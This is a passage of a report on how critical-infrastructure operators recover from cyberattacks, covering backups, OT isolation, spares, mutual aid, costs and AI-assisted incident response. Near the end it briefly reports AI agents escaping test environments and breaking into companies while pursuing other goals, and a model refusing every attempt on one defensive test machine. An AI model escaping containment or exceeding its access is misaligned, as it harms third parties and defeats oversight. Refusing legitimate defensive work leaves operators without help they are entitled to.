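An invented example shows how far this could go. Suppose that 56% of well-prepared organisations recover within a week and 16% of poorly prepared ones do, whatever happens to their backups. Suppose also that three-quarters of the organisations with intact backups are well prepared, compared with a quarter of the others. The shares recovering within a week are then

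0.75 × 56% + 0.25 × 16% = 46%

for those with intact backups and

0.25 × 56% + 0.75 × 16% = 26%

for the rest. These are the survey's figures, although backups made no difference at all.

That extreme is unlikely, because a clean copy clearly saved time in several recoveries. Banks credited the copy from Lagos with saving Maersk as much as four weeks. Backups probably do speed up recovery, but an operator that buys better backups and changes nothing else should expect a smaller gain than the survey suggests. Sophos also sells security products, and it relied on victims to judge whether their backups were compromised.

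Victims with backups also sometimes pay a ransom. In Sophos' 2026 survey, 66% of victims whose data was locked restored it from backups and 48% paid a ransom, according to a summary on the blog of the company Everywan. The shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% did both. Some of those victims may have paid to stop criminals publishing stolen data.

Faster recovery doesn't always cost less. In the United States, the share of victims who recovered within a week rose from 51% to 53% in a year, but the average cost also rose, from $1.91 million to $2.51 million, according to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026). In Britain, the share fell from 59% to 55% and the average cost fell from $2.58 million to $1.49 million, according to Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026). A few very expensive cases can greatly change an average, so these figures are a poor guide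 to the value of recovering a day sooner.

Backups of controller programs take up little storage, so most of their cost is the staff time needed to update and test them. Because a recent backup may contain the intruder's changes, the FBI and EPA tell utilities to check a backup before restoring it. For a large office network, copying speed also limits how quickly data can be restored.

### Rehearsing the identity rebuild

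Almost every other repair has to wait until the identity system is restored, and intruders have often used that system to get in. Sophos (2026) found that 79% of ransomware attacks began with what it calls an identity-based approach, such as using a stolen password, so staff will usually have reason to distrust their accounts.

Maersk spent nine days on this step, while the Irish health service, which had written instructions for it, spent a few days. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since Maersk first had to find a surviving copy. But in the 24-day schedule, cutting the step from six days to Powell's target of 24 hours would reduce the total to 19 days.

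EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, has offered a utility a one-day tabletop exercise on incident response and recovery for $67,500. The price includes about 90 days of planning, review and reporting. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented attack. This can expose confusion about who decides what, but it can't show whether the backup of the identity system works. To test the backup, staff have to use it to rebuild the system on separate machines. A rebuild takes more staff hours than a discussion, but if staff time it, the operator gets a measured rebuild time to put in its plan.

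Rehearsal doesn't shorten the investigation that comes first, and it helps less when an expert has to figure out old applications that nobody has documented, as in Ireland.

### Separating OT from office networks

Colonial Pipeline and the Irish health service both shut down systems as a precaution. An operator that can prove that attackers can't reach its operational technology has less need to do that, and its engineers have fewer machines to check afterwards.

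In July 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners published advice on separating and isolating operational technology (OT). Separation means that OT shares no active equipment with other networks, and isolation means that an operator can disconnect OT and keep operating. An operator needs separation before it can have full isolation.

Dependence on shared services is the main difficulty. The OT may use the office's identity system, backup service or even clock, so disconnecting the office can stop the plant. The agencies therefore recommend that operators test isolating all vital systems, since testing only one may miss dependencies on the others. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan.

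Operators can isolate their systems in stages. In the agencies' example, a fictional electricity company first ends remote workers' access to OT, then closes further connections until its vital systems are completely isolated. The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage, so its staff don't have to make that decision during an attack.

Separating the IT and OT networks might have spared Colonial much of its outage, since investigators found no sign that the intruders had reached the OT. But it would have helped less if the pipeline still needed the IT systems that the company chose to repair before restarting. The time saved depends on whether a plant can run without its IT systems, which separating the networks does not guarantee.

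Separation may require new network equipment and changes to how staff work, and the agencies don't estimate the cost. They acknowledge that full physical isolation may be impractical for operators with many scattered sites or services that depend on the internet. These operators can still strengthen network boundaries and encrypt links they don't control. Each step brings some benefit, so an operator can spread the cost over several years.

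### CI Fortify

The Australian government combined isolation and rebuilding in a single programme, CI Fortify, in October 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate set operators the goal of being able to cut vital OT off from the internet and all other networks for three months while still providing critical services, and to rebuild it completely if isolation fails. The directorate also advises operators to work out which spares they need and store them where staff can reach them quickly.

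CISA launched an American version on 5 May 2026. CISA asks operators to plan for a conflict in which phone and internet links, suppliers and other outside services are unreliable, and in which attackers already have some access to OT. Operators should be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months" (guidance quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, later called major disruptions inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*). Geller writes that American policy has shifted over several years from preventing attacks towards recovering from them.

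Crowell & Moring's *CISA's “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's briefing for its clients, sets out the steps. For isolation, an operator

1. identifies critical customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and sets a minimum level of service for them;
2. works out which OT it needs to provide that service;
3. updates its plans and engineering procedures so that the OT can run alone;
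4. follows warnings from CISA and the federal agency responsible for its sector, and arranges a backup way to communicate.

An operator prepares for recovery by documenting its systems, backing up important files, practising replacing equipment and switching to manual operation, and checking its recovery procedures for anything that depends on an outside connection.

The three-month target fits past recoveries reasonably well. Ukraine's power companies ran substations by hand for more than two months. An operator that could stay isolated for 90 days could complete the 24-day schedule more than three times without interrupting service. The Irish health service took 130 days to rebuild, which is longer than the target, but it is a poor comparison because so much of its work depends on shared records. Neither government has shown that a typical operator can stay isolated for three months. As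 of May, CISA had only begun the first few trial assessments of operators' preparations.

Staffing is one obstacle, because isolation breaks automated links between OT and the office, and people have to do the work those links did, perhaps for months. The Australian agency acknowledges that staffing levels, network design and business processes may prevent some operators from isolating completely at first. It tells them to put critical services first even if other services suffer. That is easier for a power company, which can choose whom to supply, than for a water utility. Andersen told reporters that water systems aren't designed to favour one customer over another.

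Many operators rely on contractors to diagnose faults remotely, and they lose that help when they isolate their systems. WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) points out that many water utilities depend on connected networks and outside services that may fail in a crisis. A utility could train its own staff to diagnose faults, but a town with two or three operators has few people to train.

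Software licences can prevent a rebuild even when the backup is clean and the hardware works. Some programs run only after a licensing server, a computer that checks whether the customer has paid, approves them. If staff can't reach that server, the restored system may be unusable. TechInformed reports that CISA wants suppliers to look for contract terms and licences that would block isolation or recovery. An operator can find such problems by trying a rebuild with its outside connections switched off.

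The most general objection is cost. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* describes the baseline as running for weeks or months without suppliers, telecom links, business networks or cloud services. Few small utilities have budgets for that, and CISA has less help to offer them. The agency ended six free assessments for operators in September 2026 because of its workload, according to Geller's *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (2026). Tatyana Bolton, head of the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, told Geller that "severe budget cuts have forced CISA into a corner".

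The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* cites the growing capability that AI gives attackers as one reason for the July advice. Isolation would be useful even without AI, since it also helps in a telecom failure or a storm.

### Spare equipment

Holding spares removes the wait for a manufacturer, which averages 128 weeks for a large transformer. With a spare controller, an engineer may be able to make the replacement in a short visit, without waiting for delivery. But a new controller is of little use without the program for its site, so the operator also needs a backup of that program.

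Stockton describes American programmes through which utilities already share some large equipment, such as the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, SpareConnect and Grid Assurance. He suggests similar pools for equipment that malicious software could destroy, and points to the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which reportedly had to replace thousands of office computers. That attack did not reach the company's operational technology (OT), so it is weaker evidence for pooling spare controllers.

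Sharing spare parts works best when utilities rarely need the same part at once. Suppose ten utilities share two identical spares and each has a 5% chance of needing one in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more utilities need one is only about 1%. In a coordinated attack, the failures would not be independent. If the attack damaged the same part at all ten utilities, eight would have to wait for a replacement.

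Utilities' control systems vary, which makes it harder to share parts and staff, but Stockton also regards the variety as a protection because an attacker has more trouble disabling many different systems at once. He suggests common standards for how systems work together as a way to gain some of the benefits of both variety and uniformity. For generators, which are very hard to replace, he thinks better protection is a more sensible investment than a stockpile.

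Spares tie up money for years and may be obsolete before anyone uses them. Cheap parts that fail in normal service are therefore the easiest to justify stocking, because the operator will eventually need them even without an attack.

### Borrowed staff

Mutual aid addresses the shortage of skilled people. American power companies relied on it after Hurricane Sandy. They have since created a Cyber Mutual Assistance programme through the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, where industry leaders coordinate with the government. The programme's more than 190 members serve over 85% of American electricity and gas customers.

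Membership provides much less help than that share might suggest. According to the American Public Power Association, participation is free, but no member has to send help, and a utility that receives help reimburses the others for their costs. An ESCC description calls the assistance "advisory and short-term". But members sign a confidentiality agreement and name a coordinator in advance, which could save days of legal work during an attack. They also meet in person twice a year.

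Stockton's doubts about whether utilities would send their experts also apply to this programme. He found that one regional grid organisation had more than 200 people for recovery after a cyberattack, a large distribution company covering several states had fewer than 50, and smaller utilities had few or none.

Stockton suggests that visiting staff start with jobs that need little local knowledge. They could restore office computers, then search logs for signs of intruders, then help defend the network against further attacks. Only people who already know the control system should work on it, because a mistake can leave a device unusable. The simpler jobs would still free the utility's own engineers for OT. He also suggests that utilities choose partners with similar software, even ones hundreds of miles away, and train with them before an attack.

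A contract with a private response firm gives an operator a better claim on help than a voluntary scheme does, but it may only change the order of the queue. The Australian agency and its partners warn that, in a crisis, operators will compete for suppliers, fuel, chemicals and incident responders. In the earlier example of a queue of 30 towns, the average wait is the same whichever town goes first. A priority contract shortens the total wait only if the fees pay for extra staff.

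Government teams face the same limit. GAO reported in 2024 that CISA had four employees and five contractors for finding and responding to attacks on OT, which CISA officials considered too few for significant attacks in several places at once. In May 2026 CISA had approval to hire 329 people, and Andersen said the regional offices, which had lost many staff, were a high priority. CSIS says CISA lacks clear authority to direct other federal agencies during a crisis, so more staff alone would not guarantee a coordinated response.

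### Many attacks at once, reinfection, or both

Operators worried about a long wait for outside help should buy what they can use without it, and those worried that the intruder will return should invest in rebuilding their systems better. The table gives a judgement for each measure, based on the mechanisms and cases described above.

| Measure | When many operators need help at once | Against reinfection |
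|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Very useful, because local staff can restore service | Keeps the service going while staff repeat the rebuild |
| Offline known-good backups | Very useful if the operator holds its own copy | Very useful, because the rebuild starts from a clean copy |
| Rehearsed identity rebuild | Useful, because staff need fewer outside experts | Very useful if staff also replace stolen passwords |
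| Separated OT | Useful, because fewer sites may need repairs | Very useful, because a return to the office network is less likely to reach the plant |
| Spare equipment | Very useful on site, much less so in a shared pool | Little help unless the replacement also has clean software |
| Mutual aid | Weak if the helpers are also under attack | Some help with searching for the intruder |

Backups help with both problems because a failed rebuild puts the operator back in the queue. Take the earlier region with 30 stopped sites, five crews and repairs of two days each. If 30% of repairs fail, the crews must carry out about

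30 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 43

repairs, which takes about 17 days. If clean copies and careful checking cut the failure rate to 5%, they need about 32 repairs and 13 days. The saving reaches towns whose own repairs would have succeeded, since they no longer wait behind repeated work elsewhere.

For a small water utility, manual drills and its own clean copy of each controller program look like the best first investments. They address the longest waits and cost little compared with rebuilding a network. A hospital or benefits office has more to gain from investing in backups and the identity system, because its staff cannot do most of the work by hand for long. Large power companies have a stronger case for buying spare equipment, because software cannot replace a transformer.

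### Who benefits and who pays

An operator pays for all of its preparation but receives only part of the benefit. The customers of NotPetya's victims lost roughly four times as much as the victims did. Suppose that an outage costs an operator $200,000 a day and everybody else $800,000, and that the operator has a 5% chance of an outage this year. An exercise at EPRI's price of $67,500 would shorten that outage by three days. The expected saving for the operator is

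0.05 × 3 × $200,000 = $30,000,

which is less than half the price. For society as a whole, it is

0.05 × 3 × $1,000,000 = $150,000,

or more than twice the price. A careful manager would turn down an exercise that the public would want the company to hold. The operator would need a yearly risk above 11% to break even, while the public would break even at about 2%. Real figures will differ, and an exercise may bring benefits for several years, but the gap remains whenever others bear much of the loss.

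Stockton notes that utilities with regulated prices would also find the capacity to recover alone from a rare disaster very expensive, and difficult to justify to regulators, shareholders and elected officials. A company that expects a rescue has less reason to prepare, which is one objection to the British government's loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover.

Rules can close some of the gap. NERC's standards require operators of the most important American grid control centres to test their recovery plans at least every 15 months. For water, a 2018 federal law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their electronic systems, and to prepare an emergency response plan. Braham, with about 1,700 people, falls below that threshold. Neither rule sets a maximum outage, but Britain's standard for restarting the grid does. Such a deadline is harder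 to satisfy with a plan that exists only on paper, though regulators still have to judge whether the operator could meet it.

CI Fortify is voluntary in the United States, but Crowell & Moring expects it to become a baseline that regulators, insurers and courts may use to judge whether a company prepared properly. The firm sells advice on that question, though there is some precedent for its view. PHMSA proposed penalties against Colonial partly for its alleged failure to plan for a manual restart. CSIS notes that cooperation with the government during an attack is also voluntary for most private operators.

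Small water utilities need money more than another standard. The American Water Works Association wrote to congressional leaders in August 2026, after the attacks on water systems. AWWA (2026) asked them to

- allow existing water grants to pay for cybersecurity training;
- renew the grant programme that helps state and local governments with cybersecurity;
- extend to cybersecurity a scheme that sends travelling experts to rural water systems;
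- create an independent body, under EPA oversight, to set minimum cybersecurity requirements for the sector.

These were requests, and most concern security in general. A utility could spend a training grant on preventing break-ins and still have nobody who can run its pumps by hand. Grants would do more for recovery if they required a timed manual drill or a test restoration from backup.

Insurers whose policies cover lost business have a direct interest in shorter outages. They commonly ask applicants about offline backups, which gives companies a reason to buy them. Insurance also pays for help after an attack, and it covered Nevada's $1.3 million in contractors' bills. But insurance can't make up for a shortage of responders. Insurers also have no financial reason to consider losses they don't cover, which were more than 90% of the total in the Lloyd's blackout scenario.

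## Can defenders use AI to restore service faster?

AI might ease the shortage of responders by letting each one do more. Much of a recovery is desk work, such as reading logs, comparing settings with a clean copy, repairing software and deciding what to restore first. AI tools can already do some of this, though tests so far have been better at measuring how complete the work is than how many days it saves. AI helps much less with steps that require someone to drive to a site or accept a risk.

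### Finding what the intruder touched

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models investigate a break-in. Researchers from Alibaba and a Hong Kong university staged attacks on ten cloud servers and copied the disks. They gave 23 models the copies, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. Each model had to work out what had happened and write a repair plan. At least 60% of the attackers' actions had triggered no alert, so a model that followed up only the alerts would miss most of the damage. Three AI models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

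| Model | Finding the problems | Planning the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (best overall) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| GLM-5.1 (can be downloaded) | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (lowest for finding) | 52.4% | 32.9% |

No model found every problem on any of the ten machines and planned a fix for each. The models usually proposed a correct first step, such as removing a malicious file, but left out later ones, such as changing stolen passwords or checking that the service still worked. An operator that followed such a plan could easily have to repeat the rebuild.

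The models also scored lower on finding the intruder's ways back in (58.8% on average) than on finding malicious files, programs and connections (75.4%). However, a conventional scanner scored only 2.1% on the ways back in, so even a mediocre model would help an operator that has nothing else. Missing a way back in matters most if staff clean the machine instead of wiping it.

These scores are probably out of date, because the best planning score in the Claude Opus series rose from 56.4% to 65.7% over three releases and newer models have come out since. They may also be too high for some models, because the three models used as graders were among the 23 tested. The test also used cloud servers, which keep far more evidence than a typical pump controller.

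### Planning the repair

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes an AI agent built to respond to attacks and compares it with general models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All failed about equally often, but the specialised agent had the shortest recovery time in the tests. That time is a score in which every failed plan counts as 20, so it does not convert into days of outage. The agent needed about 20 minutes to plan five actions. That delay hardly matters in a recovery that lasts weeks, but it could matter in the first hour, while ransomware is still spreading.

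AI advice in that first hour can also be inconsistent. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model gave different answers when asked, in several equivalent ways, whether to shut a system down immediately in a suspected ransomware infection. Five answers from one model are only an illustration, but the Irish health service and Colonial Pipeline both faced this decision, and it determined much of what followed.

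Operators can test an AI tool's repair commands in a digital twin, a software copy of the system, before using them on real machines. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) counts a recovery as successful only if the plan completes all six stages and its commands work in the twin. But the twin has to match the real system, so an operator with no record of its own network would struggle to build one.

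AI might help create that record. A model that can read old code and settings could draft a list of applications, which the Irish health service lacked. Staff should have the list drafted and corrected before an attack, because ransomware may lock the files the model would need. A model could also try to recreate a lost controller program, but an engineer would have to test the result on the equipment, since a wrong setting can damage a pump.

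### What faster desk work would save

Suppose that AI shortens every step of the 24-day schedule, with these invented figures.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 4 days | 2 days |
| Identity system | 6 days | 5 days |
| Servers (office machines rebuilt at the same time) | 9 days | 6 days |
| Checks | 5 days | 4 days |
| Total | 24 days | 17 days |

The time saved is worthwhile only if the faster work is reliable enough. If one rebuild in ten fails without AI, the earlier formula gives an expected time of 24 ÷ 0.9 = 26.7 days. With AI, the expected time is 17 ÷ (1 − p), where p is the chance that a rebuild fails, and it stays below 26.7 days until p reaches about 0.36. The operator can therefore accept more failures and still recover sooner on average, although very long recoveries would become more common.

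Small savings also add up when operators share repair crews. In the queue of 30 towns and five crews, each repair takes two days and the average wait is 7 days. If an AI tool helped crews diagnose faults and cut each repair to a day and a half, the average wait would fall to

1.5 × (30 ÷ 5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.25 days.

If each repair takes half a day less, towns get their water back an average of 1.75 days sooner, because each crew also reaches the next town earlier.

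The crews would still have to drive to all 30 towns, and AI would not shorten the 128-week wait for a large transformer once the order is in a manufacturer's queue. AI could assemble the evidence that a system is safe to reconnect, but a safety officer still has to judge it and take responsibility for the restart. A port that had stopped exchanging data with a shipping company would probably also want a named person to vouch for the repair before reconnecting.

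A survey that found faster recovery among companies with AI tools would be hard to interpret, for the same reasons that the surveys on backups are.

### Restoring power

AI could help grid operators decide where to send crews and how much demand to expect as they reconnect customers. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes weather models that let utilities place crews before a storm arrives, and tools that analyze large amounts of data to detect faults. These uses could shorten an outage, but CSIS gives no restoration times and describes AI in the electricity sector as still at the pilot stage.

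Few grid operators use AI for the tasks where it would help most in a restart. CSIS cites a survey by the International Energy Agency in which 70% of grid operators used AI to manage and plan their equipment, but only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it as an adviser. Their caution is reasonable during a black start, when a mistake can cause a second collapse. Better demand forecasts could still help engineers choose which block of customers to reconnect next, but engineers could reconnect customers no faster than staff could operate the switches.

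### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Software repair in 2026 is an example, backed by data, of work that moves only as fast as people can do it. The AI company Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
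| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some were probably mistaken. Anthropic says human review limits the pace of the work, and it had yet to report many of the flaws it had confirmed because it lacked the capacity.

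VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count, 217 fixes, with only 15 of them since early September, while the number of possible flaws grew by 11,813. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to definitions. The lower count covers flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the higher one also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the models, so each has an interest in its own interpretation, but the gap between possible flaws and fixes is large on either count.

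Part of the gap exists because some reports need no fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. Real flaws also take time to fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average and that some maintainers had asked for reports to come more slowly. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic now tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

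Companies using Claude to repair their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, much faster than open-source projects. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies changing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. An infrastructure operator is in a similar position to these companies if its own engineers understand a system and can approve changes to it. If only a supplier can do that, a repair that AI drafts in minutes may wait days for approval.

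The gap probably overstates the delay in an emergency, because a volunteer fixing a flaw that nobody has exploited is under less pressure than an engineer whose town has no water. But it leaves out a later delay, since a fix does nothing until operators install it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that operators often cannot take industrial systems offline to install fixes, and that known flaws can stay open for years. Testing the fix is also risky, because industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, according to Sabin (2026) in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*.

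### When the operator is cut off

An AI tool that runs on its developer's servers needs an internet connection, which an operator may lose during an attack or, if it follows CI Fortify, deliberately cut. In an ordinary attack, staff could still reach the tool from a separate computer with a mobile connection, but they would have to send out logs that may contain passwords and network plans. The operator should therefore agree beforehand on what it may send and to whom.

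A downloaded model that runs on the operator's own equipment avoids both problems. In the SecRespond test, the downloadable model GLM-5.1 scored 2.7 points below the best model on finding problems and 6.5 points below it on planning repairs. Large models need expensive computers, so a small town would probably depend on a contractor or a state team to bring one. Whoever keeps the model would also have to store it, like a backup, where an intruder could not reach it.

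Some tools may also refuse to help. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten SecRespond machines, so its score covers only nine. Developers restrict such work because the same skills help attackers. Anthropic has a programme that lifts some restrictions for verified security professionals. An operator that plans to rely on Claude would need to find out before an attack whether it or its contractor qualifies.

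An agent that can change systems needs a powerful login, but after an attack staff may not trust the identity system that issues it. The agents that escaped from test environments this year are another reason for caution, because they broke into companies as a side effect of pursuing other goals, Simonovich wrote in POWER. During an investigation, an operator can limit both risks by giving the agent copies of the disks and having staff make any changes to the live systems.

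### Programmes for small utilities

A US executive order of June 2026 directed federal agencies to help critical infrastructure operators, including local utilities and rural hospitals, get AI security tools, according to S&P Global. At the end of August, the government began Project Watershed 250, a six-month trial in Texas. The trial offers water utilities free security and AI tools from 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, and its lessons will inform any expansion to other states (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*).

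AI companies have started their own programmes. OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised models, training and technical support for essential services, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). It adds that many operators need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a programme that offers OT defenders its models, threat research and on-site engineers. Its 11 founding partners include security companies and equipment makers that operators already use. Constantin reports that it is unclear how they will test fixes without disrupting utilities, and quotes Anthropic as saying that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix".

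Smaller schemes supply people as well as software. Greig (2026) reports in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute are putting $10 million into tools, installation and training for up to 500 utilities. That is $20,000 per utility if all 500 places are filled, less than a third of the price of EPRI's one-day exercise.

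The Water Watch Center, which the National Rural Water Association runs with the hacker group DEF CON Franklin, pays security companies to monitor and advise rural utilities. By November, it was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). More than 100 systems had contacted it since August (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*), which is less than 0.1% of the country's water and wastewater systems. The centre seeks funding from charitable grants, and its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

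These programmes mostly offer monitoring, training and help with finding flaws, which should prevent some outages but may do little to shorten the rest. Organisers have announced participant counts but no recovery times. The Texas trial could measure the effect on recovery if some utilities timed a test restoration with the AI tools and similar utilities timed one without them.
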